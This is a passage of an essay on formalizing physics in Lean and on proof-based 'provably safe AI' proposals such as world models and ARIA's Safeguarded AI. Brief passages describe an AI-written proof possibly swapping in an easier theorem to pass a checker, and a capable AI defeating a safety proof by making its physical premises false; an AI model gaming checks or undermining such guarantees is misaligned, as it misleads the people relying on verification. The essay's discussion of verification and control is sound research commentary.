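Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted. The marks also appear when the proof uses a result that depends on a `sorry`, so they do not replace an audit with `#print axioms`. The display can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows check marks beside a nonsensical proof that exploits a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean handles text.

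The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the AI's proof in isolation, rechecks it with the kernel, and confirms that it proves the statement in that file. This prevents the AI from substituting an easier theorem unnoticed. But if the person wrote the quantifiers in the wrong order, comparator will still accept a proof of that mistaken statement.

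## From a physical law to a measured number

A faithful statement with a sound proof can still lead to a wrong number, because the calculation also depends on measurements and physical assumptions. Measuring the surface area of a powder is one example. Tyler Josephson's group, which also worked on dimensional analysis, has formalized both the theory behind this measurement and a program that analyses the data.

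A porous solid can have more than a thousand square metres of surface per gram, most of it inside tiny pores. Chemists estimate this area from adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a surface. They cool the sample, add nitrogen in steps, and record how much sticks at each pressure. The resulting curve, measured at a fixed temperature, is called an isotherm.

### One layer of gas

In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) begin with Irving Langmuir's theory of 1918, in which gas forms at most one layer. It assumes that all sites on the surface are equivalent and that the gas and the surface are in equilibrium. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure P and to the concentration S of empty sites. They leave at a rate proportional to the concentration A of occupied sites. In equilibrium the two rates are equal:

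k_ad · P · S = k_d · A

With K = k_ad/k_d, this gives A = KPS, so the occupied fraction is

θ = A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP)

Half the sites are occupied when KP = 1, and nine-tenths when KP = 9.

The Lean proof needs two hypotheses that the informal derivation leaves out, k_d ≠ 0 and S ≠ 0. If k_d were zero, no molecule would leave the surface and K would be undefined. If S were zero, the rate equation would make A zero too, so the surface would have no sites. In the paper's first manuscript, one equation in the handwritten derivation used the empty sites instead of the total sites. A reader found the error after the authors and referees had missed it.

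### Many layers

Real gases form multiple layers on a surface. BET theory, which Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller published in 1938, allows any number of layers. It assumes that the surface is uniform, that the layers beyond the first do not interact, and that every layer above the first binds as strongly as the gas binds to its own liquid.

Let s₀ be the bare area and sᵢ the area under exactly i layers. The balance of rates between neighbouring layers gives sᵢ = C·xⁱ·s₀, where x is proportional to the pressure and C is large if the first layer binds much more strongly than the rest. The total area is A = Σ sᵢ. If one layer holds a volume V₀ of gas per unit of area, the total volume is V = V₀ Σ i·sᵢ. Two standard sums, Σ xⁱ = x/(1 − x) and Σ i·xⁱ = x/(1 − x)², both starting at i = 1, then give

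V/(V₀A) = Cx / ((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx))

The sums converge only if x is less than 1, and the Lean theorem requires 0 < x < 1. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanBET*, which continues this work, that the 1938 derivation lacks this condition. Without it, the formula can give impossible results, such as about −1 layers of gas on the surface when C = 100 and x = 2.

A second gap concerns the pressure scale. Chemists plot adsorption against P/P₀, where P₀ is the saturation pressure, at which the gas condenses into a liquid. To use the formula, they need x = P/P₀. The 1938 paper argues that x = 1 at P₀, because the adsorbed volume becomes infinite at P₀ and the formula becomes infinite at x = 1. Bobbin and colleagues found that this argument holds only if C is at least 1. For smaller C, the formula also becomes infinite at x = 1/(1 − C). They therefore made x = P/P₀ a hypothesis, written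 as P₀ = 1/C_L, where C_L = x/P.

This gap is easy to fix on paper by specifying the lowest pressure at which the volume becomes infinite. With C = ½, the second infinity is at x = 2, and a rising pressure reaches x = 1 first. But the argument would still depend on the physical claim that gas on the surface condenses at the same pressure as gas elsewhere, and Lean cannot check that claim.

The Lean code also takes the sequence sᵢ = C·xⁱ·s₀ as a definition. Most of the physical assumptions enter through the balance of rates that leads to this sequence, and that step has not been formalized.

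### From a straight line to square metres

Let p = P/P₀, let n be the volume of gas adsorbed per gram, and let n_m be the volume that would form one complete layer. Rearranging the BET equation gives

p/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(C·n_m) + ((C − 1)/(C·n_m)) · p

Plotting the left side against p therefore gives a straight line with slope m and intercept b, from which chemists calculate n_m = 1/(m + b) and C = 1 + m/b.

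Take C = 100 and n_m = 1 cm³ per gram, with the gas volume converted to standard temperature and pressure. The slope is 99/100 = 0.99 and the intercept is 1/100 = 0.01. Going the other way, 1/(0.99 + 0.01) = 1 and 1 + 0.99/0.01 = 100. The area then follows in three steps:

1. A mole of gas occupies about 22,414 cm³ under standard conditions, so 1 cm³ is 4.46 · 10⁻⁵ moles.
2. This is 2.69 · 10¹⁹ molecules.
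3. Each nitrogen molecule covers about 0.162 nm², or 1.62 · 10⁻¹⁹ m², so the layer covers about 4.35 m² per gram.

Lean proofs cover only part of this calculation.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| BET equation from the layer model | Lean proof, given 0 < x < 1 and P₀ = 1/C_L |
| Slope and intercept from C and n_m | Lean proof |
| Best line through the chosen readings | Lean proof, for exact arithmetic |
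| Pressures and volumes of gas | Measurement |
| Choice of readings to fit | Convention |
| 0.162 nm² per molecule | Estimate from the density of liquid nitrogen |
| Layers that behave as assumed | The model being right |

The last row is often the weakest. An experimentalist who heard about the BET proof from a member of the Lean project replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Bobbin and colleagues agree, and claim only to have established the theory's logic.

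### Which readings to fit

Real isotherms follow the BET equation only over part of the pressure range, so the analyst has to choose which readings to fit. Ugwuanyi and colleagues cite a study in which 61 laboratories analysed the same isotherms. For some materials, the largest reported surface area was more than five times the smallest.

Many laboratories use four criteria to choose the pressure range, mostly due to Jean Rouquerol. Over the range, n(1 − p) must not decrease. C and n_m must be positive. The pressure at which the first layer is complete must lie within the range, and the fitted equation must predict that pressure to within 20%.

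An invented example shows why these are not enough. Suppose n is 0.885, 1.113 and 1.400 cm³ per gram at p = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. The first two readings match the surface above, but the third is about 8% too high, perhaps because gas has begun to condense in the pores.

| Range fitted | C | n_m (cm³/g) | Area (m²/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 100 | 1.00 | 4.35 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 50 | 1.10 | 4.78 |
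| 0.15 to 0.25 | 21 | 1.20 | 5.21 |

All three ranges meet the four criteria. BETSI, a Python program, removes the choice by trying every range and adding a fifth rule. Among the acceptable ranges, it keeps those that extend to the highest pressure, then takes the one that best predicts the pressure at which the layer is complete. Here it selects the range that gives 5.21, the value furthest from the original surface. Real analyses also require more readings and a good fit, which makes such an outcome less likely.

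LeanBET is a version of BETSI written in Lean, with proofs about each stage. The proofs show that it tries every range of consecutive readings and no others, that its fitted line minimizes the squared error, and that any result it returns satisfies the five rules. Whether those rules select the right area remains unproven.

The theorems about the criteria and the final choice also apply only when the program accepts a range, so a program that rejected every range would satisfy them. Ugwuanyi and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their first version drew straight lines between readings to find the pressure of the complete layer, whereas BETSI uses smooth curves. Both methods met the specification but sometimes selected different ranges, and Ugwuanyi and colleagues found the difference only by comparing their results with BETSI's output.

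The proofs concern exact real numbers, but the program computes with rounded ones. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly greater than 0.3, so a comparison very close to a threshold could give the wrong result. Such errors are unlikely to matter for adsorption, where experimental noise is far larger. LeanBET matched BETSI to machine precision on 18 of 19 test isotherms. For the other, from a porous crystal called UiO-66, the areas differ by 0.03%, and the team has not found out why.

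### Error bounds in the statement

LeanBET has no theorem about how far the computed area can be from the true area when a material only roughly obeys the BET equation. Such a theorem would also need to specify the conditions under which the approximation holds (its regime of validity) and bound the error under those conditions.

The kinetic energy ½mv² from the first section gives a simple example. Let `relKE m c v` be the energy according to special relativity. A Lean statement could read:

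```
theorem kineticEnergy_approx (hm : 0 < m) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hv : |v| ≤ c / 10) :
    |relKE m c v - m * v ^ 2 / 2| ≤ relKE m c v / 100
```

The hypothesis `hv` restricts the theorem to speeds up to a tenth of the speed of light, and the conclusion limits the error to 1%. The theorem is true because the relative error is never more than v²/c². At six-tenths of the speed of light, this bound is 36% and the actual error is 28%. A theorem stating only that the error approaches zero as v does would be weaker, because it would give no numerical bound on the error at any particular speed.

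Statements like this one compare what two theories predict for the same system, and they can be true even if both theories are wrong about nature. Krippendorf and colleagues think formalization could similarly help bound the difference between two approximate methods of calculation.

### From many particles to a smooth density

In *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, Miller (2026) connects two theories of the same particles. In the first, N particles obey Newton's laws, and the force on each is the average of the forces from all the others. In the second, a density f describes how much matter is at each position and velocity, and the Vlasov equation determines how f changes. The second theory is much easier to use when N is enormous.

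The comparison needs a distance between two distributions of matter. If they are piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the grains must move to turn one pile into the other, counting changes in velocity as well as position. The central theorem, due to Roland Dobrushin, states that two solutions f and g of the Vlasov equation satisfy

W₁(f_t, g_t) ≤ e^(Ct) · W₁(f₀, g₀)

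where C = 2·max(1, L), and L limits how quickly the force changes with distance. The proof pairs each grain of one pile with a grain of the other and bounds how fast partners can separate. A finite set of particles is itself an exact solution of the Vlasov equation, so g can be the N particles. If they start close to f, they stay close for a while.

The bound grows exponentially with time, which limits how long it is useful. With L = 1 and an initial distance of 0.001, it is 0.0074 at time 1, 0.40 at time 3 and 22 at time 5. The actual difference may still be small at time 5, but the theorem no longer guarantees that.

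The regime excludes the best-known applications, gravity and the electric force, because L has to be finite and these forces grow without limit as two particles approach each other. Miller describes the derivation from Newton's laws as an open problem for these forces, solved only for softened versions of them.

Miller directed an AI system that wrote the Lean code. The order of quantifiers causes trouble here too. The Lean version of Dobrushin's theorem fixes f and g before asserting that some C exists, so C could depend on the number of particles, N. The theorem about the limit N → ∞ requires one C for every N. The proof of Dobrushin's theorem uses C = 2·max(1, L), which does not depend on N, but the statement does not include this formula, and the limit theorem takes the estimate with a single C as a hypothesis. Adding the formula to the statement would help to close the gap.

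An earlier version had a worse fault. A solution has to pass a test for every smooth function that is zero outside a bounded region. The code used a symbol that had once meant "smooth" in Mathlib but had come to mean "analytic", a stronger property. The only analytic function that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere, so everything counted as a solution. The project still compiled, and Miller noticed the fault by reading the definition.

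### From colliding spheres to fluids

Miller's particles affect one another at a distance. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) instead starts from hard spheres that interact only when they collide, and derives the equations of fluid flow with a pen-and-paper proof. Hilbert asked for this link between atoms and continuous matter in 1900.

The derivation has two stages. The first starts with N spheres of diameter ε in a box of side 1 and derives the Boltzmann equation, which describes the density of particles at each position and velocity. N grows and ε shrinks while the collision rate α = Nε² stays fixed. In the second stage, α also grows. Collisions become so frequent that the gas near each point is almost in equilibrium, and its density, velocity and temperature are enough to describe it.

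The first stage was harder. The Boltzmann equation treats colliding particles as independent, but two spheres are not independent if they have already collided or are linked through collisions with others. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the equation still holds for a short time. The second stage needs it to hold for longer and longer times as α grows, and over long times spheres can collide repeatedly. Deng and colleagues showed that these repeated collisions are too rare to matter. Kenig (2026) explains the argument in *On particles and waves*, a tribute to Deng, who received a Fields Medal for this and related work.

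Their theorem for the first stage has the form described above. The error is at most ε^θ for some fixed θ > 0, as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution up to a time t and

max(1, α) · max(1, A) · max(1, t) ≪ √(log|log ε|)

where A measures the size of the solution. The right side grows extraordinarily slowly. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 · 10²⁵ molecules roughly 3.7 · 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Treating them as spheres gives α ≈ 3.4 million, while the right side is about 1.75. Even α = 10 would require spheres with diameters below 10 to the power −10⁴³. The theorem therefore justifies the equations as a limit but gives no error bound for actual air. Experiments support the use of the Boltzmann equation for air much better than the theorem does.

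This limit does not apply to liquids. The spheres fill a share of the box proportional to Nε³ = αε, which goes to zero, whereas molecules in water are tightly packed. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects on these grounds that the limit describes a rescaled gas instead of a true fluid, and that Hilbert's problem remains open in general. The objection describes the scope fairly, but Deng and colleagues claim only a derivation through Boltzmann's theory of dilute gases.

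### Infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations

One result of the second stage is the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of air and water. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions to these equations can "blow up", meaning that a flow that starts smoothly, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) lists Lean versions of this result for infinite space and for a periodic box.

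A similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, needs no outside force. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), the construction repeatedly adds localized oscillations to a smooth flow, making the differences in velocity between neighbouring points as large as desired.

Real fluids do not reach infinite speed, and neither do the colliding spheres. Collisions conserve energy, so if the total energy is E, a sphere of mass m cannot move faster than √(2E/m). The two theories do not contradict each other, because the theorem that connects them applies only while the fluid equations have a smooth solution and the fluid moves much more slowly than its molecules.

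The equations would stop describing air accurately long before the blowup. The version of the equations in these proofs treats the fluid as incompressible, which is a good approximation for air only up to about 100 metres per second. The equations also ignore individual molecules, so they fail for details smaller than the distance a molecule travels between collisions, about 70 nanometres in ordinary air.

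A formal theorem about air that relies on these equations therefore needs a limit on speed that holds everywhere and for the whole period the theorem covers. Before 2026, people could still hope to prove that a smooth start and a smooth outside force always keep the speed finite. The blowup proofs rule that out, so checking the initial state is not enough, and the proof has to bound the speed for the particular flow.

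## Can a formal physical theory serve as a verified world model?

Some AI safety researchers want to use theorems about physical systems to limit what AI can do. Before each action, an AI that controls a machine would have to supply a proof that the action is safe, and a simple program would check the proof. Such a proof needs a premise about how the action affects the world, which the researchers call a world model. Formal physics is an obvious place to look for one.

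### The demand for world models

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose hardware that carries out a request only after checking a proof that the request meets a formal specification. The hardware could be a DNA synthesizer, a drone or a computer chip. An AI could find the proof, however long, because a few hundred lines of code can check it. The specification also has to match the physical device. Tegmark and Omohundro write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that someone then has to bound the error. They suggest that formalizing "the hierarchy of approximations used by physicists" would be a valuable step.

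Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails, relative to the world model. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide:

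| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
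| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Formal physics matters most for level 4. Leaving probabilities aside, a simplified model is a sound abstraction if it allows every behaviour of the real system, even if it also allows behaviours that never occur. A theorem about all of the model's behaviours therefore also holds for the real system.

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems too high. Level 3 describes them better, because engineers base such models partly on measurement and experience, and few if any come with a formal derivation from fundamental laws.

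### A vehicle that stops within 25 metres

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes are guaranteed to slow it by at least 8 m/s every second. Let x be the distance it has covered since braking began, v its speed and a its acceleration. A Lean theorem about its stopping distance could read:

```
theorem braking_distance (x v a : ℝ → ℝ) (T : ℝ)
    (hx : ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, HasDerivAt x (v t) t)
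    (hv : ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, HasDerivAt v (a t) t)
    (x0 : x 0 = 0) (v0 : v 0 = 20)
    (forward : ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, 0 ≤ v t)
    (brakes : ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, a t ≤ -8) :
    ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, x t ≤ 25
```

`Set.Icc 0 T` is the interval of times from 0 to T. The proof uses the quantity v²/2 + 8x. Its rate of change is va + 8v = v(a + 8), which is never positive, because v is at least 0 and a is at most −8. The quantity starts at 200, so it never exceeds that value. Since v²/2 is not negative, 8x is at most 200, and x is at most 25 metres. The deceleration need not be constant, so the theorem covers every way of braking at 8 m/s² or harder. Engineers call a function used this way a barrier function.

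On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 20²/(2 · 4) = 50 metres to stop. After 25 metres it is still moving at √200, or about 14 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its hypothesis `brakes` is false for this road, so it does not apply to this journey.

Replacing −8 with −4 and 25 with 50 restores the guarantee. The same proof works with v²/2 + 4x, and the new theorem covers both dry and wet roads. However, the vehicle now has to keep 50 metres clear even on a dry day. If it can see only 25 metres ahead, it must slow down to 14 m/s. If every vehicle is 5 metres long and keeps its full stopping distance from the one in front, a lane of traffic at 20 m/s carries 2,400 vehicles an hour under the original assumption and about 1,300 under the new one.

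The model still leaves out factors such as brake delay and speedometer error. If the brakes take half a second to respond and the true speed can be 1 m/s higher than the speedometer shows, the stopping distance on a wet road grows to about 66 metres. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², a vehicle needs 200 metres even with no brake delay or speedometer error.

A wide assumption can also make a model useless for a different question. A deceleration of "at least 4 m/s²" allows the vehicle to stop almost instantly. This is harmless in a proof that the vehicle won't hit an obstacle ahead, but a proof that the driver behind is safe at any reasonable distance also needs an upper limit on the deceleration.

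Monitoring the road restricts a vehicle less than always assuming the worst conditions. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, the world model includes the weather, and monitors check its assumptions during the journey. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over, with a shorter list of safety rules and weaker assumptions about the road. A vehicle with a rain sensor could assume a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² on dry roads and 4 m/s² on wet ones. The proof must then also assume that the sensor recognizes a wet road before the vehicle reaches it. A monitor that only measured deceleration would detect the problem after braking had begun, when the vehicle should already have been driving more slowly.

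### What formal physics can supply

The braking theorem needs several kinds of information, and formal physics libraries contain only some of them.

| Needed for the safety proof | In the braking example | In formal physics libraries |
|---|---|---|
| States | Position and speed | Types for many physical objects, often with units |
| Dynamics of this system | How the brakes and tyres slow it | General laws and idealized systems |
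| Range of each parameter | Deceleration of at least 4 m/s² | Theorems for all values that satisfy a hypothesis, but rarely measured ranges |
| Initial conditions | Speed of at most 21 m/s | Usually an arbitrary starting state |
| Probabilities | Chance of ice | Probability theory, but not failure rates |
| What the model omits | Brake delay, slopes, oil on the road | Explicit hypotheses and a few error bounds |

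The libraries are strongest at general conditional statements, such as "if the deceleration is at least b, the vehicle stops within v²/(2b)". Safety proofs need many of these, and with a shared library, engineers would not each have to prove them again. The measured values have to come from elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even perfect physical laws would not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physics.

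Probabilistic guarantees have the same limitation. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps remains safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps a second and ε equal to one in a million, this bound is 96.5% after an hour and 37% after about 28 hours. The formula requires the chance of error at each step to be at most ε whatever happened before. If ε only limits each step's average chance of error across possible histories, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which reaches zero after about 28 hours. Lean can check both formulas, but someone has to estimate ε from experience.

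Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody has a credible probability for it. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind separately. In the braking theorem, that means proving the result for every deceleration in a range without assigning a probability to each one.

Formal physics could contribute most on omissions, by proving bounds on the error of a simpler model. Few such theorems are strong enough yet. Deng and colleagues derived fluid equations from colliding particles, but ordinary air is very far from meeting the derivation's conditions, so it could not support a level 4 model of the air around a drone. Some newer tools work directly on a computed approximation. Krippendorf and colleagues cite ∂-CROWN, which certifies how closely a neural network satisfies a differential equation over a whole region. Bounding the error of the solution still requires assumptions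 about the equation and its initial or boundary conditions.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One team of researchers would develop a language for world models, another would train AI to help experts build them, and a third would apply the results.

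The programme cancelled the AI training phase in November 2025. Its director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. This made a team dedicated to developing those skills seem much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought the programme would probably not have selected one. The programme also widened its toolkit, which had been aimed narrowly at controlling physical systems, to include software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge.

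By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. It moved the £18 million meant for AI training into tools.

Work on world models continues, mainly on languages for writing them. Existing models use many formalisms, including differential equations, random processes and circuit diagrams, and Ammann wants one mathematical framework in which people and AI agents can combine them. The framework should handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. State spaces may be continuous or even infinite-dimensional, but they must be σ-compact, meaning that a sequence of compact pieces covers the whole space. The plane of positions and speeds qualifies, because ever larger discs cover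 it. A space of fluid flows qualifies only with a suitable definition of when two flows are close. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams intend to produce a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation, which others would use to write the models.

Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. Just as a database language does not include data, a language for world models does not include friction coefficients or laws of fluid flow. Formal physics libraries could supply some of the laws if someone translates them into the new framework.

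The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA says its call for proposals had separate tracks for teams that build verified components and a team that attacks them. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. For complex scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. The programme ends in late 2027, so it has postponed the applications that depend most on physics.

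Tegmark has also moved towards software. His *Provably Safe AI* (2025) recommends using neural networks to write verified code instead of deploying the networks themselves, and describes an effort to verify the messaging app Signal. The world model for such a program can be little more than a list of permitted inputs and things an attacker can do. Physics still matters, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware.

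### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the proposals promise guarantees that no engineered system has ever had. One example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check its landing software for internal faults, but the proof did not cover the descent itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

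Models are imperfect, but Dalrymple and colleagues rightly point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Relying on test drives from dry days also means assuming a dry road, but a record of a million safe miles does not list that assumption. The braking theorem includes it as a named hypothesis that any reader can challenge. This does not show that a good enough model exists for a given problem.

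Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have an accurate model of the world, so people should be able to build one too. This argument is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan. A capable AI might also rely on a learned model that nobody can audit, which is level 1 in their ranking of world models.

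Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The example supports using approximate models with generous safety margins, but not machine-checked proofs in particular, since engineers achieved most of this improvement without them.

#### Impossible according to whom?

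Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot do what is provably impossible. In the physical world, this holds only if the premises of the proof are true. For example, a proof that a vehicle stops within 25 metres of braking may assume a dry road, and on a wet road the vehicle can travel further. An intelligent adversary would try to make such a premise false, for instance by pouring oil on the road, rather than look for an error in the proof.

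Omohundro replied, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that fluid mechanics, elasticity and the engineering disciplines have formal models grounded in those laws by experiments and arguments. Other commenters disagreed about how well the levels connect. One argued that approximations are local to each application, that engineers often rely on measurements at the higher level, and that they overbuild their systems to suppress effects they cannot model. This commenter thought nobody could predict in detail how water freezes under pressure from quantum field theory alone. Another replied that the fundamental laws would give the right freezing point on an unlimited computer, and that physicists know what each approximation leaves out.

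Both can be right, because laws can determine an outcome that nobody can derive from them. A safety proof needs either that derivation or a measured premise in its place. The work in Lean so far supports the sceptic on this point. Omohundro's example of a field formalizing its models is chemical physics, as done by Josephson's group. The group's proofs about gas adsorption verify the logic of a theory that experimentalists consider inaccurate.

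Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. They only need to build a machine whose behaviour they can bound, not predict how an arbitrary machine behaves. This also answers part of Young's objection, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, that even simplified forms of an AI's verification of its own meaning are NP-complete and so computationally intractable. Such results concern the hardest cases, many of which designers can avoid. Young also argues that there are physical and informational limits on specifying safe behaviour, which are harder to avoid by design.

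#### The DNA synthesizer

Biology is the critics' strongest example. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even the data needed to start a simulation are out of reach. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and thinks proving a DNA sequence harmless is far beyond current science.

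A commenter on Dickson's article called this a straw man, because the proposal was only to build synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues do propose that, and it is much easier because, if the pathogens are on a list, the machine can compare sequences without modelling a body. But they also imagine an AI that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a fixed limit. Tegmark and Omohundro write of designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson's criticism is fair to these broader claims but does not apply to the narrower proposal.

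#### Where AI has helped

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but doubted that it would help much with modelling until it was superhuman. AI does now help find proofs, and agents also write many of the definitions and statements in formal physics. But they mostly formalize physics that people have already worked out. AI can formalize a textbook's law of friction in Lean, for example, but someone still has to measure the friction on a particular road.

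Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof about a machine applies to the actual machine, which might have a hidden defect or a secret modification. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem. Tegmark and Omohundro would use protected manufacturing and sensors that detect tampering, but each measure depends on further physical assumptions.

### Engineered systems and open environments

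The disagreement narrows when the system operates in a bounded environment. A machine in a locked warehouse has a known floor, a known maximum load and no visitors. Its designers can measure the friction, limit the speed and shut the machine down if a sensor detects water on the floor. They can also change the warehouse to fit the model, for instance by roughening the floor, which is usually easier than refining the model.

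Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI*, propose a small test of this kind, a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. They also want the formal model of mechanical engineering that the lock would need. The lock's parts are few and rigid, but a proof would have to cover manufacturing tolerances, wear and every shape of tool. A critic who had declined to co-author the 2024 paper offered to bet up to $10,000, to be settled by the end of 2026, that nobody would try to build such a lock or that the attempt would fail. The critic supports the research but argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its social surroundings, since even a perfect lock does not help if the owner gives away the key.

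On a public road, the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing them by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the safety proof to cover all of them. This avoids predicting what a person will do, but a wide set leaves the vehicle few options. If a pedestrian can step out 5 metres ahead on a wet road, even a vehicle that brakes without delay at 4 m/s² must drive no faster than √(2 · 4 · 5), or about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). If a pedestrian can step out at any distance, only a stationary vehicle can be proved safe. Allowing useful speeds means assuming that people will not do certain things that they sometimes do.

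Some environments have no usable list of possible effects. Another commenter on Dickson's article considers a program that interacts with servers across the internet. It is feasible to prove that the program has no bugs, but proving that its normal requests never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server would require a model of all those servers. Dickson makes a similar point about chatbots, whose answers anyone can post online, put in a speech or send to a stranger. Formal physics does not help much here, because the missing knowledge is about other people's software, intentions and reactions.

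Omohundro aims to make infrastructure resist a specified class of attacks, such as attempts to extract a cryptographic key. This is a bounded problem, narrower than proving that a powerful AI will always behave well. One commenter noted that it leaves a gap, because an AI might act outside the protected infrastructure.

### A checked layer for AI reasoning

Krippendorf and colleagues describe a more modest role for formal physics. They see a library as an "interpretable and trustworthy layer" in which AI systems can reason about physics, alongside large models that learn from data. An AI would use the library's definitions and theorems to propose a result and get immediate feedback from the proof assistant. The library would not have to describe the whole environment.

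In the braking example, an AI planner could propose a speed for a wet road with 25 metres of visibility. Lean would accept a proof that 14 m/s is safe under the model, since 14² = 196 is less than 2 · 4 · 25 = 200. It would reject any proof for 15 m/s, since 15² = 225 is more than 200. This check catches mistakes in the planner's reasoning even if nobody understands how the planner works. The deceleration of 4 m/s² still comes from outside the library.

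A prediction might come from a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns against relying on accurate predictions alone, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. Average accuracy can also hide errors in important cases. A network trained mostly on dry roads could have excellent average accuracy and still predict half the true stopping distance in the rain.

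*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that people can analyse formally and whose error they can measure. A formal library could use a bound on that error as a hypothesis. If a network estimates the available deceleration as 5 m/s² and is never wrong by more than 1 m/s², the true value is at least 4 m/s², and the 50-metre theorem applies. Lean can check that inference in a fraction of a second, but establishing the 1 m/s² bound requires tests on real roads, including icy ones.
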